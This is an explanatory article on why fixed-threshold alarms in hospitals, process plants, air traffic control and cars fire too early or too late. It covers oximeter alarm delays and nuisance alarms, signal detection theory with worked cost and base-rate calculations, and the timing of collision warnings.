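# Threshold-crossing alarms in human-agent teams: why fixed triggers fire too early or too late, and what can replace them

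## What a threshold-crossing alarm is and why it matters in a team

A threshold-crossing alarm is a sound or light that a machine uses to draw a person away from other work when a measured value passes a preset limit. Someone chooses a quantity that changes when things go wrong and sets the limit for it. Hospitals, aircraft, chemical plants and power stations all depend on such alarms.

The low-oxygen alarm on a hospital bedside monitor is an example of a threshold-crossing alarm. A clip on the patient's finger shines red and infrared light through the tissue. Oxygen-rich blood absorbs more of the infrared and oxygen-poor blood absorbs more of the red, so the monitor can work out the oxygen saturation, which is the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen. The monitor then compares the saturation with a lower limit, which is 90% in many hospitals.

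If the saturation falls to 88%, the alarm doesn't sound immediately. Philips' *FAST SpO2 Algorithm* (2025), a technical note on the company's own monitors, lists four successive delays: about 10 seconds of signal processing; 5, 10 or 20 seconds of averaging; an alarm delay that the hospital can set from 0 to 30 seconds (10 by default); and up to 4 seconds for the system to raise the alarm. With 10 seconds of averaging and the default alarm delay, the alarm sounds roughly half a minute after the saturation changes. If the reading rises back above the limit before the alarm delay ends, the monitor gives no alarm.

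A nurse hears an alarm whichever way she is facing. According to Herdt, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2025) in *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms*, the sound breaks her concentration on whatever she was looking at, and she searches for the flashing light that shows where the trouble is. She stops, walks over, and checks the patient and the clip. Sometimes the alarm works as intended. In *Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi*, a child's caregiver recalled an alarm that sounded as the child's oxygen saturation dropped to 89%. The caregiver called the nurse, and the staff could turn up the oxygen. A health worker in the same study complained that false alarms could keep staff checking monitors all day.

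### Who watches and who acts

The monitor in this story is an agent, a machine that does part of a shared task and can signal to a person. Other examples are an autopilot and a robot or software assistant that stops to ask a question. The nurse is the operator, the person who supervises the agent, or the process it monitors, and has to respond to its alarms.

In this team, the monitor takes a reading every second or two, all night, and the operator comes only when a reading crosses the limit. No ward could get the same coverage from its nurses alone. Staff typically check a ward patient's vital signs every four hours, which leaves the patient unmonitored 96% of the time, according to *A critical assessment of monitoring practices, patient deterioration, and alarm fatigue* (Curry and Jungquist, 2014).

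Having someone watch the screen full-time wouldn't solve this either. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined how automating an industrial process can add to the operator's problems, including boredom, instead of removing them. Citing vigilance research from 1950, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Detecting rare abnormalities therefore requires an automatic alarm that makes a sound. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a blog post that quotes the passage, raises the question of who notices when the alarm itself isn't working.

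An alarm can also mislead by staying silent, because a nurse who relies on it to watch a patient tends to take silence as a sign that the patient is fine. In *Patterns of unexpected in-hospital deaths*, Lynn and Curry (2011) argue from physiology and clinical experience that this conclusion does real harm on general wards, where staff who would once have acted on a patient's breathlessness now discount it because the monitor is quiet. People draw the same conclusion from the silence of a human colleague who has promised to report any change, but the colleague has some idea of which changes are worth reporting.

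Alarms also come with a deadline. In the definitions the OPC Foundation reproduces from IEC 62682, an alarm-management standard for the process industries, the "allowable response time" is the longest an operator can take after the alarm sounds and still avoid the consequence. A condition that someone can look into when time allows gets only an "alert". An operator who hears an alarm should therefore be able to assume that something needs doing and that it can't wait, but either assumption can be false.

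### False alarms, nuisance alarms and misses

A false alarm sounds when the condition it is meant to detect is absent. For example, the patient shivers, the light signal gets noisy, and the monitor calculates an oxygen saturation of 84% for someone whose blood has plenty of oxygen. Better sensors and signal processing help prevent such alarms.

They don't help with a nuisance alarm, which is technically correct but calls for no action. The saturation really did fall to 88%, but the sleeping patient had briefly stopped breathing and started again unaided. Curry and Jungquist report that when continuous oxygen monitoring reached general wards in 1999, these self-correcting dips were very common, and many abandoned the systems because of the noise. In *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, Masabo, Waswa and colleagues (2026) recorded 565,413 alarms from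 49 newborns in a Kenyan hospital, and 87% of them lasted 30 seconds or less. They infer that many of these needed no response. That seems likely, but short alarms aren't always harmless, and the inference rests mostly on duration.

Definitions of a nuisance alarm differ. IEC 62682 covers alarms that sound excessively or unnecessarily, or that fail to clear after the operator has responded. Herdt and colleagues judge whether an alarm is false by the event, but whether it is a nuisance by what the information is worth to the operator. They see alarms as a backup to the operator's own monitoring, so an alarm about a real problem becomes a nuisance once the operator has seen the problem coming. Hospital researchers more often ask whether anyone had to treat the patient. Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, count an alarm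 as actionable only if staff intervene against a physiological decline within a certain time, and checking on the patient doesn't qualify. Citing earlier studies, they put the actionable share of intensive-care alarms below 23%. Such a figure depends a good deal on whether it includes alarms that prompt a useful check even when the nurse finds nothing wrong.

Despite this, most computational attempts to reduce the number of alarms have targeted false alarms without addressing relevance, according to the literature review *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine*.

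A miss is a real event for which no alarm sounds, or none in time to act. In a teaching case from Curry and Jungquist, a woman on routine extra oxygen after surgery has been in pain all night and falls asleep after another dose of an opioid. The nurse sees a perfect oxygen saturation on the monitor and decides not to wake her, and four hours later she is dead. Opioids can suppress breathing, and as Lynn and Curry explain, extra oxygen can hold the saturation above 90% while breathing fails and carbon dioxide builds up. In such a case, the monitor measures the saturation and compares it with the threshold correctly throughout.

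Telling these cases apart takes context, which is whatever changes the meaning of a reading: the state of the process, the other signals, the task, and what the operator knows and is doing. The newborns in Kenya are a clear example. High oxygen saturation is a good sign in a baby breathing room air, but a warning in a premature baby on extra oxygen, because too much oxygen raises the risk of damage to the retina. The monitors had a default upper limit of 96% for both. Masabo and colleagues had recommended that staff switch off the upper limit for babies on room air, but staff didn't do so consistently. About half of all the oxygen readings fell outside the limits, and most of those were above the upper limit.

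### The alarm as a team member's signal

In 2004, Gary Klein, David Woods, Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman and Paul Feltovich approached the problem through teamwork. Their short article, *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, derives requirements for machines from what people do when they coordinate well. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) had already asked that users be able to see what an automated agent is doing and will do next, and be able to redirect it.

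Klein and colleagues list four requirements for joint activity. Participants have to enter into a Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to work together, compromise on their own short-term goals, and repair misunderstandings. Anyone who means to drop out has to signal it. For example, a driver rushing a passenger to hospital puts on the emergency blinkers so that other drivers stop expecting normal behaviour. Participants also have to be predictable, because people can't plan around a partner whose actions they can't anticipate. They have to be directable, so that each can change what the others are doing as conditions and priorities shift. And they have to maintain common ground, the shared knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that let the recipient of a brief signal understand it.

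The ninth of the ten challenges is managing attention, on which Woods had already written a theory. Good team members make an effort to work out what the others need to notice, point them to the signals that matter, and hold back the ones that don't. During an Army exercise, a critical event appeared on the large shared display, but the brigade commander couldn't tell from it whether one of his staff had noticed the event, so he called the man to make sure.

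Machines are bad both at noticing when a teammate is struggling and at showing when they are struggling themselves. An autopilot can correct for ice on a wing, without the crew knowing, until it can barely correct any further. The article asks how an agent could recognise that a teammate is having trouble but hasn't yet failed, and how and when it should reveal that it is nearing its own limit. Designers usually add threshold-crossing alarms, but the authors think these fail in practice. They write that "rigid and context-insensitive thresholds" will typically be crossed too early, so that the agent interrupts too often and too soon, or too late, so that it interrupts too little.

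They assert this from experience, and the article reports no experiment or alarm counts. It is also unclear what would count against the claim, since any fixed limit on a noisy signal will sometimes trigger too early and sometimes too late. The claims worth testing are that these errors are large enough to matter to the people who receive the alarms, and that another way of triggering the alarms would do better.

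The article also gives a reason to expect that replacing fixed limits will have a drawback. According to the article, people readily hand tasks to simple, transparent mechanisms but hesitate to trust complicated ones, and a more adaptable agent may be less predictable. A nurse can easily predict when an alarm with a fixed limit of 90% will sound. An alarm that took context into account might sound at 91% one night and stay quiet at 86% the next, and she would have to understand why before she could rely on it.

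Fixed limits are also directable, at least on paper, since staff can change them by hand, but staff seldom seem to do so. In *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, the limit differed from the preset value in only 35 of 1,873 alarms about the patient's condition, or 1.9%. Fixed limits are weak on common ground, because a limit on one reading takes no account of the opioid dose, the extra oxygen, or whether the nurse is already at the bed. The tenth challenge in the article, limiting the effort that coordination takes, applies here too, because each alarm takes the operator's time and attention even though the machine can sound it with almost no effort.

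### Is the number wrong, or is a number the wrong trigger?

Complaints about fixed alarms tend to conflate whether the threshold is set at the right value with whether a threshold is the right kind of trigger at all.

The history of the 90% limit for oxygen alarms gives some reason to doubt it. According to Lynn and Curry, the limit dates from the early 1980s, and nobody derived it from patient data; ten below a hundred was a convenient round figure. They accept that it works very well in the operating room, where the main danger is a sudden loss of the airway and an expert stands by with time to act. On an ordinary ward, it catches many people. *Research and clinical implications of emerging evidence*, a review of breathing problems after surgery, cites a study in which 37% of patients met the 90% criterion, many of them in no acute danger of respiratory arrest. Small changes to the limit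 can have large effects. *An Evidence Based Approach to Reduce Nuisance* reports that Johns Hopkins Hospital cut oxygen alarms in one unit by 63% when it lowered the limit from 90% to 88%. That figure doesn't show whether the lower limit missed anyone in danger.

Lynn and Curry think that adjusting the alarm threshold won't solve the problem. In sepsis and heart failure, the patient breathes harder from early on, which keeps oxygen saturation steady while the illness advances. Saturation then falls late and fast, so no threshold on it could give an early warning. They want alarms that recognise patterns across several signals over time, an approach that was still in development and unproven when they wrote. Their best evidence against the existing method is a 2009 meta-analysis of randomised trials with 22,992 patients, which found that threshold-based oxygen monitoring did not improve outcomes.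 This is a serious result, but it doesn't show that the problem lies in using a threshold at all, because a badly chosen threshold or a slow response from staff could also explain it.

Curry's writing shows why it helps to keep the questions apart. In 2011 he and Lynn said that lowering the oxygen limit on wards "defies all logic". Three years later he and Jungquist credited Dartmouth with excellent outcomes after it had lowered its limit to 80%. Dartmouth, which combined this limit with a 15-second delay, reported far fewer emergency calls and transfers to intensive care. Yet Curry and Jungquist still held that no limit on oxygen saturation can give early warning of the kind of decline that sepsis produces, and that nurses have to catch it by judgement. These two views are compatible, because Dartmouth seems to have found a better limit for its wards, but no limit would give early warning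 for a septic patient whose saturation is holding steady.

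## Why one number cannot suit every situation

Signal detection theory can show how much of an alarm's trouble comes from where its threshold is set and how much from the reading itself. Engineers devised it in the 1950s to measure how well electronic receivers picked radio signals out of noise, and psychologists soon applied it to human perception. Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* introduces the idea with a person looking down a foggy street at night. Faint footsteps, a vague outline and a trace of perfume together give evidence, weak or strong, that someone is coming. The evidence is usually stronger when someone is there, but the fog and the sounds vary, so an empty street sometimes produces more evidence than an occupied one.

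### Two overlapping distributions

The readings of an oxygen monitor vary in the same way. Suppose a hospital sorted thousands of them by whether the patient was safe or needed help at the time. The safe group would include some low readings caused by shivering or brief pauses in breathing, and the group needing help would include some high readings caused by extra oxygen. A graph of the two groups would show two overlapping humps.

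In the standard version of the theory, both humps are normal distributions (bell curves) with the same spread. To simplify the sums, we reverse the saturation scale so that higher numbers mean more danger, and call the result x. We measure x from the average safe reading in standard deviations, the usual measure of spread, so the safe readings centre on 0 and the dangerous ones on d′ ("d prime"), the discriminability. If d′ is 0, the humps coincide and the reading carries no information about the patient. If d′ is 4, they barely overlap.

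The alarm sounds whenever x passes a cut-off. The hit rate is the share of dangerous occasions on which it sounds, and the miss rate is the share on which it doesn't. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe occasions on which it sounds, which differs from the share of alarms that are false. Anyone applying the theory also has to define danger. If danger means that the patient needs help, a dip that corrects itself is a safe occasion, and an alarm that clinicians would call a nuisance counts as a false alarm.

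With a d′ of 2, a cut-off halfway between the humps, at 1, gives a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%. Moving the cut-off up to 2 reduces the false-alarm rate to about 2%, but the alarm then misses half of all dangerous events. Moving it down to 0 catches 98% of dangerous events, but the alarm then sounds on half of all safe occasions. Engineers plot these pairs of rates as a curve, the receiver operating characteristic. Changing the cut-off only moves the alarm along its curve, and reaching a better curve requires a higher d′. Klein and colleagues' complaints that machines interrupt too much or too little correspond to the two ends of the curve. If a condition builds up gradually, moving the cut-off also changes the lead time, the time the operator has left to act.

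### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

The best place on the curve depends on what each error costs. Call the cost of a false alarm C_FA and the cost of a miss C_miss, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. If a reading implies that the probability of danger is p, sounding the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA, and staying silent has an expected cost of p × C_miss. The alarm should sound when silence would cost more, which is when

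p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the alarm should sound when the probability of danger exceeds 50%. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 1/101, or just under 1%. The alarm will then often sound when danger is unlikely, so most of its alarms may be false even though each one was worth sounding.

This is the best defence of the fail-safe approach described in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*. Designers who take this approach set thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible, and most of the resulting alarms are false. The defence weakens if frequent false alarms make people slower to respond, because C_FA must then include part of the harm from later misses.

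*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the cost rule to security operations centres, where analysts sort through warnings of possible computer intrusions. The rule replaces the usual fixed threshold, such as 50%, and needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about one in ten alerts rated at 10% should be real. The framework adds a safety rule that escalates very uncertain alerts even when they fall slightly below the threshold. This is hard to reconcile with the cost rule, because C_miss should already include all the harm from a miss. The extra rule makes sense mainly if analysts have reason to distrust the probabilities or the cost estimates.

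### From a probability to a cut-off

An ordinary bedside monitor has only a reading to work with and no probability. To turn the cost rule into a cut-off on the reading, a designer also needs the base rate, b, which is how often danger occurs among all the occasions monitored. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the odds of danger after a reading of x:

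odds of danger = b/(1 − b) × L(x)

Here L(x) is the likelihood ratio, the height of the danger curve at x divided by the height of the safe curve. For normal curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on d′ and 0,

L(x) = exp(−(x − d′)²/2) / exp(−x²/2) = exp(d′x − d′²/2)

In terms of odds, the cost rule is to sound the alarm when the odds of danger exceed C_FA/C_miss. That happens when L(x) exceeds

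β = (1 − b)/b × C_FA/C_miss

At the best cut-off, x*, the likelihood ratio equals β. Taking logarithms gives d′x* − d′²/2 = ln(β), and therefore

x* = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

The first term is the midpoint between the peaks of the two curves, where they cross. The second term moves the cut-off away from that midpoint. β is larger when dangers are rare, which raises the cut-off, and smaller when a miss would do more harm, which lowers it. Landy points out that these effects oppose each other for airport baggage screeners, because bombs are extremely rare and missing one is disastrous.

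People don't make this adjustment well by judgement. In the experiments Landy reviews, observers typically shifted their criterion in the right direction when events became rarer or the payoffs changed, but not as far as the formula requires. These were mostly laboratory tasks, but the results give some reason to doubt that someone who sets an alarm limit by feel will move it far enough.

### The same monitor in two places

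Suppose a hospital uses the same monitor, with a d′ of 2, on a general ward and in a high-risk unit, and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm in both. On the ward, 1 occasion in 1,000 is dangerous, so β is 999/100, or 9.99, and the best cut-off is 1 + 2.30/2, or about 2.15. In the high-risk unit, 1 occasion in 10 is dangerous, so β is 9/100, or 0.09, and the best cut-off is 1 − 2.41/2, or about −0.20, which is below the average safe reading.

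The costs below count a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 100.

| Setting and cut-off | Events missed | Safe occasions with a false alarm | Cost per 1,000 occasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward, its own cut-off (2.15) | 56% | 1.6% | 72 |
| Ward, the unit's cut-off (−0.20) | 1.4% | 58% | 582 |
| High-risk unit, its own cut-off (−0.20) | 1.4% | 58% | 660 |
| High-risk unit, the ward's cut-off (2.15) | 56% | 1.6% | 5,613 |

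Swapping the cut-offs makes the total cost about eight times as high in either place. On the ward, a cut-off at the midpoint would give a total cost of 174, compared with 100 for switching the alarm off. In the high-risk unit, it would give a total cost of 1,730, compared with 900 for an alarm that sounded on every occasion. If both places had the same number of occasions, the best shared cut-off would be about 0.16. The total cost would be 59% higher than with two separate cut-offs, and the ward's nurses would get false alarms on 43% of safe occasions instead of 1.6%.

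Designers seldom know the base rate this precisely. *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) scores car alarms by the same kind of expected cost, but treats the frequency of each driving situation as unknown and likely to vary greatly between uses. A manufacturer that ships one factory setting to every customer also faces base rates that are unknown and vary between customers.

The same change to an alarm limit can have different results in different procedures, even within one hospital. *Do higher alarm thresholds for arterial blood pressure lead to less perioperative hypotension?* (2022) compared 4,222 surgical patients before and after their hospital raised the preset limits for low blood pressure so that alarms would sound sooner. The average proportion of low readings didn't change, although the risk of ever falling below a mean pressure of 65 mmHg was 16% lower afterwards.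 After the change, fewer patients had low pressure in procedures where it was uncommon, but patients had more episodes in procedures where it was common.

The formula implies the opposite, since a more sensitive alarm should help most where events are common. The researchers suggest that anaesthetists may have disabled an alarm that sounded too often, but this is a guess. The study only compared two periods, so something else may have changed between them. Still, the formula assumes that someone acts on every alarm, so it can be badly wrong if people switch the alarm off.

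### Why most alarms about rare dangers are false

An operator who hears an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be true. This probability, called the positive predictive value, depends heavily on the base rate.

Take a much better detector than the one above, with a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, which implies a d′ of almost 4. Out of 100,000 occasions at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, 100 are dangerous, and the alarm sounds on 99 of them. It also sounds on 5% of the 99,900 safe occasions, which is 4,995 times. By Bayes' rule,

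positive predictive value = 99 / (99 + 4,995) = 1.9%

So about 98% of the alarms are false. With the same detector and a base rate of 1 in 10, 31% would be false.

In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) varied only how often critical events occurred. As events became more common, the share of alarms that were true rose from 10% to 90%, while the share of quiet periods that were really safe fell from 98% to 41%. They argue that operators can learn these two shares from experience but cannot directly observe the hit rate or the false-alarm rate. An operator may therefore learn that a detector's alarms are nearly always wrong, even though an engineer sees that it correctly stays silent on 95% of safe occasions.

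Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) observe that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have a low positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are true), because danger is usually so rare. In the example, raising the threshold until half of the alarms were true would mean missing about 21% of dangerous events instead of 1%. Making half of the alarms true while keeping the 99% hit rate would require a d′ of about 5.4, or about 7.1 if the danger occurred once in a million occasions.

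*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) showed analytically that even when a car's warning system has a high hit rate and a low false-alarm rate, the probability that an alarm signals a real collision can be quite low, because collisions are so rare. Engineers already had cheap and reliable radars, low-noise sensors and accurate algorithms for particular kinds of crash, such as rear-end collisions, but most alarms could still be false. Experience with other technologies suggested that drivers would dislike these false alarms.

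Driving data suggest the problem is large. Smith and Zhang (2004), in *SAfety VEhicles using adaptive Interface Technology (Task 9)*, a review for a US road-safety programme, cite an estimate that a driver has a rear-end collision about once every 25 years. Early data from the first 15 drivers in a field trial of collision warnings showed about 4 alerts per 100 miles. At that rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would get about 480 alerts a year, or about 12,000 alerts for every rear-end collision.

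Even the base rate in this calculation is uncertain. Smith and Zhang also cite an estimate that a vehicle has a 9% chance of striking another in a police-recorded rear-end crash over a working life of 11.5 years, or about one such crash in 128 years of driving. Including near misses would raise the number of occasions that deserve an alert, perhaps by a lot, and a warning that prevents a crash is clearly useful. Smith and Zhang accept that near misses count, but still expect unnecessary alerts that come more than once an hour to outnumber appropriate ones by several orders of magnitude.

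A threshold can be right even if its alarms have a low positive predictive value. If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, an alarm with a 2% chance of being true is worth sounding. The collision alerts are harder to defend this way. With one collision in 12,000 alerts, a miss would have to be roughly 12,000 times as harmful as an unnecessary alert for the average alert to do as much good as harm.

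### Why better operators receive worse warnings

The base rate also depends on the operator's skill, which calculations like the ones above ignore by treating danger as something that arrives at a fixed rate. In a chemical plant, a skilled operator notices the temperature drifting and corrects it long before it reaches the limit. This prevents events that would have made alarms true, so the base rate falls while the false alarms continue. In *Why better operators receive worse warnings*, Meyer and Bitan (2002) showed that the diagnostic value of an imperfect alarm therefore generally falls as the operator gets better. They showed this first for a simple case with two states and two possible signals, and then in an experiment in which people controlled a simulated process.

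The detector with the 99% hit rate and 5% false-alarm rate shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the process becomes dangerous on 5% of occasions under a novice but only 1% under an expert, who prevents four out of five of those events. About 51% of the novice's alarms would be true, but only 17% of the expert's. The expert may well conclude that the alarm is poor and the novice that it is decent, and both would be accurately describing their experience with the same device.

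This makes workplaces harder to compare. A unit in which few alarms are true may have a bad alarm system, or it may have staff who deal with problems early. Neither the share of alarms that are true nor the share that lead to treatment can distinguish between the two, so a hospital that judged its monitors by either figure could penalise the ward with the best nurses. Counting the dangerous events that still occur, along with the hit and false-alarm rates, would give a fairer picture, but someone would have to find the events that set off no alarm.

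So the best cut-off also depends on who is on duty. With a d′ of 2 and misses weighted 100 times as heavily as false alarms, it would be about 0.17 for the novice and 1.0 for the expert. Setting it permanently for the expert would be risky, because the same person may prevent fewer events when tired or busy with something else. The base rate would then rise, and an alarm tuned to the expert's good days would miss more of the events.

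### What a better threshold can fix

A better threshold can correct a poor balance between misses and false alarms. It can also account for known differences between situations if the alarm system receives information about which situation it is in. Herdt and colleagues describe industrial alarms with a separate threshold for each operating mode, so a pump can have one limit during start-up and another during normal running.

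A single threshold on a calibrated probability can suit several situations, because the probability already takes the base rate into account, as long as the harm of a missed event relative to a false alarm is the same in all of them. But if designers choose the threshold to reach a target alarm rate, some kinds of event may never trigger an alarm. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* (2025) describes a simulation of warnings about nine symptoms that might get worse after cancer treatment. One version applied a risk threshold of 41% to every symptom to hold the combined alarm rate at 10%. It would have given no alarms for anxiety or nausea, the two symptoms that worsened least often.

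If the predicted risks are accurate, the cost rule makes 41% the right threshold only when a miss is about 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm. Nausea did produce alarms with its own threshold of 22.9%, which implies a ratio of about 3.4. Those alarms caught 34.5% of the cases in which nausea worsened, and 28.5% of the alarms were true, against a base rate of 9.2%. The researchers chose both thresholds to limit how many alarms staff would get, and did not base them on how bad patients or clinicians considered a missed warning.

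Sometimes a single cut-off is not enough. The formula for x* assumes that safe and dangerous readings are equally spread out. If dangerous readings vary more widely, the curves cross in two places, and Landy shows that the best rule is to respond to both very high and very low values. Adding a second limit improves the thresholds but doesn't change the reading itself.

### What only better discriminability can fix

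No threshold can remove the overlap between the humps. On the general ward, the best cut-off missed 56% of dangerous events, which most hospitals would find intolerable. Anyone who objects to that figure is in effect treating a miss as worse than 100 false alarms. If a miss counts as much as 10,000 false alarms, the best cut-off drops to about −0.15 and misses fall below 2%, but the alarm sounds on 56% of safe occasions. With a d′ of 2, moving the threshold can only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. With a d′ of 3 and a miss again counted as 100 false alarms, the best cut-off would reduce misses from 56% to 23% and the false-alarm rate from 1.6% to 1.2%.

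Raising d′ requires better information, such as a cleaner sensor or a second signal. The early sepsis that Lynn and Curry describe is an extreme case, because the d′ of the oxygen saturation reading is close to zero.

Air traffic control gives a less extreme example. *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) takes the formal separation limit to be 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. Controllers consider more than distance. When many aircraft are climbing and descending, two planes 8 miles apart may need urgent action because they could close in while the controller is busy elsewhere. In level cruise, two planes 6 miles apart may not worry the controller much. A single distance limit can't get both cases right, because the more dangerous pair is farther apart. An alarm that also used the planes' climb rates and headings could distinguish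 the two cases.

The paper proposes replacing the division into danger and no danger with degrees of danger between 0 and 1. That would make the scoring fairer, since an alarm for planes that almost broke the limit would no longer count as a complete error. It wouldn't by itself give the alarm any information about which planes were climbing.

Using one cut-off everywhere also does less harm when discriminability is better. The best cut-offs for the ward and the high-risk unit are 2.35 standard deviations apart when d′ is 2, but only 1.18 apart when d′ is 4. When d′ is 4, even swapping the two cut-offs would leave the ward slightly better off than with no alarm (a loss of 81 against 100) and the unit better off than with a constant alarm (776 against 900). When d′ is 2, the swapped cut-offs are about six times worse than those alternatives.

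## How timing makes the same alarm too early or too late

Signal detection theory treats each occasion as a single reading, but most hazards take time to develop. An alarm's lead time is the time between when it sounds and the last moment at which action can still help. If the operator needs longer than that to react, the alarm is too late. "Too early" is harder to define, because extra warning rarely does harm when the danger is real. But many developing hazards go away by themselves, so the sooner an alarm sounds, the more often it is unnecessary.

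### A fixed distance at two speeds

Suppose a car sounds a warning whenever a stationary obstacle is 40 m ahead. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², which is a hard stop. At a speed of v, the car covers 1.5v before the brakes come on and v²/(2 × 7) while it slows down, so the driver needs

distance = 1.5v + v²/14

At 10 m/s (36 km/h), the driver needs 15 m to react and 7 m to brake, or about 22 m in total. A warning at 40 m leaves 18 m to spare, and on a town street it would often sound for a parked car the driver was about to steer around. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), the driver needs 45 m to react and 64 m to brake, or about 109 m. A warning at 40 m then comes 1.3 seconds before impact, so the car hits the obstacle at full speed before the driver's foot reaches the brake. The 40 m limit matches the stopping distance only at about 55 km/h.

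No other distance would work at both speeds. A limit of 109 m would protect the fast driver, but it would sound almost 11 seconds before the slow car reached the obstacle. Time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed, works better as a trigger. The driver needs 2.2 seconds at 10 m/s and 3.6 seconds at 30 m/s. A single limit of 3.6 seconds would suit the fast car and sound at 36 m in the slow one, only 1.4 seconds earlier than needed.

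Even then, the calculation assumes a particular driver and manoeuvre. Jones (2007) works through a similar case at 60 mph (97 km/h) in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, an MIT master's thesis on forward collision warnings. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs about 87 m to stop. A driver who is distracted, or who doubts the warning and looks up to check, might take 3 seconds to react and need about 128 m. If the next lane is free, the quicker driver can swerve around the obstacle in about 70 m. The right moment for the warning therefore depends on the driver's attention and the surrounding traffic, which time to collision does not measure.

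### Why early alarms are more often unnecessary

Jones gives two reasons why earlier collision warnings are more often wrong. Sensors are less accurate at long range, so an object beside the road can appear to be in the lane. The situation also has more time to change. For example, a car going round a bend points at a roadside object for a fraction of a second, and a simple algorithm that projects the car's path straight ahead predicts a crash. Perfect sensors wouldn't prevent this warning, because the error is in predicting what the driver will do next.

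Patients' readings also tend to recover. In *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization*, Welch, Kanter and colleagues (2015) used data from ward monitors made by their employer, Sotera Wireless. Of the alarms for fast breathing, 71% would have lasted 30 seconds or less, and 95% resolved on their own within two minutes. In *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit*, Lansdowne, Strauss and Scully (2016) of the US Food and Drug Administration simulated low-oxygen alarms on 962 patient records, using a limit of 90% and a 15-second delay. In 71% of the alarms, oxygen saturation was back above the limit within a minute of first falling below it.

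Unnecessary alarms are difficult to count directly. *Generalized Philosophy of Alerting with Applications for Parallel Approach Collision Prevention* (Winder and Kuchar, 2000) defines a false alarm as an alert that wasn't necessary to prevent the hazard, which would include many nuisance alarms. The paper points out that once an alert sounds, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. If a driver brakes after a warning and stops in time, the warning may have prevented a crash, or the driver may have been about to brake anyway. Designers therefore have to estimate how many alerts are unnecessary from a model of how people behave with and without alerts.

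### The system operating characteristic

*Collision alerting system evaluation methodology for ground vehicles* (Kuchar, 1997) uses such models to draw a system operating characteristic. For each possible threshold, this curve plots the probability that an alert is successful (no collision follows) against the probability that it is unnecessary (no collision would have happened without the alert). It resembles the receiver operating characteristic but covers the whole system, including the sensors, the vehicle and the person's response.

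An invented example shows how the curve arises. Suppose 1,000 drivers travelling at 30 m/s get within 160 m of a stationary obstacle without braking. 990 have seen it and will brake in time, and 10 have not seen it and will hit it unless something alerts them. Drivers take an average of 1.5 seconds to react to the alert, with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds. The number who still haven't braked falls as they approach the obstacle.

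| Distance at alert | Drivers alerted | Unnecessary alerts | Successful alerts | Collisions prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 m | 1,000 | 99% | over 99.9% | 10.0 |
| 140 m | 500 | 98% | over 99.9% | 9.8 |
| 120 m | 100 | 90% | 98% | 7.6 |
| 100 m | 20 | 50% | 63% | 2.7 |
| 80 m | 10 | 0% | 3% | 0.3 |

Plotting the successful share against the unnecessary share gives the curve. An ideal system would sit in the top left corner, where every alert is necessary and successful. On the diagonal, a collision is equally likely with or without the alert. Jones notes that a system can fall below the diagonal if its alerts distract drivers at a critical moment and cause accidents.

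The share of successful alerts makes early thresholds look better than they are, because it includes all the drivers who never needed an alert. The trade-off is clearer from the number of unnecessary alerts added for each extra collision prevented. That number is about 16 when the threshold moves from 100 m to 120 m, about 180 from 120 m to 140 m, and about 2,500 from 140 m to 160 m. Designers can then use the cost rule to decide how far back to set the threshold.

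Much of the difficulty in this example comes from variation in drivers' reaction times. If every driver took exactly 1.5 seconds to react, an alert at 110 m would prevent all ten collisions. Kuchar similarly found that uncertainty about human response time affected the performance of a simplified rear-end collision system most, while the expected sensor errors hardly mattered. In a system like this, a better sensor would improve discriminability but do little for safety, whereas helping drivers react more consistently would allow later alerts.

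### Testing earlier warnings

Jones tried to speed up drivers' responses by warning them twice. In a driving simulator, 24 MIT students each faced eight staged hazards, such as an oncoming car turning across their lane, while doing tasks such as reading a paper map. They faced two hazards under each of four conditions: no warnings, a late warning at 2.4 seconds to collision, the late warning plus an early one at 5.4 seconds, and both warnings with the early one displayed as a frame around the hazard.

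The four conditions, in that order, had 2, 3, 2 and 1 collisions in 48 events each, and the differences weren't significant. A more sensitive measure was how often drivers came within 2.4 seconds of a collision. This happened in 22 events with no warnings, 23 with the late warning alone, 20 with the plain early warning and 12 with the framed one. Only the framed warning differed significantly from the others. Warning drivers earlier seems to have helped little unless they could see at once what the warning was about.

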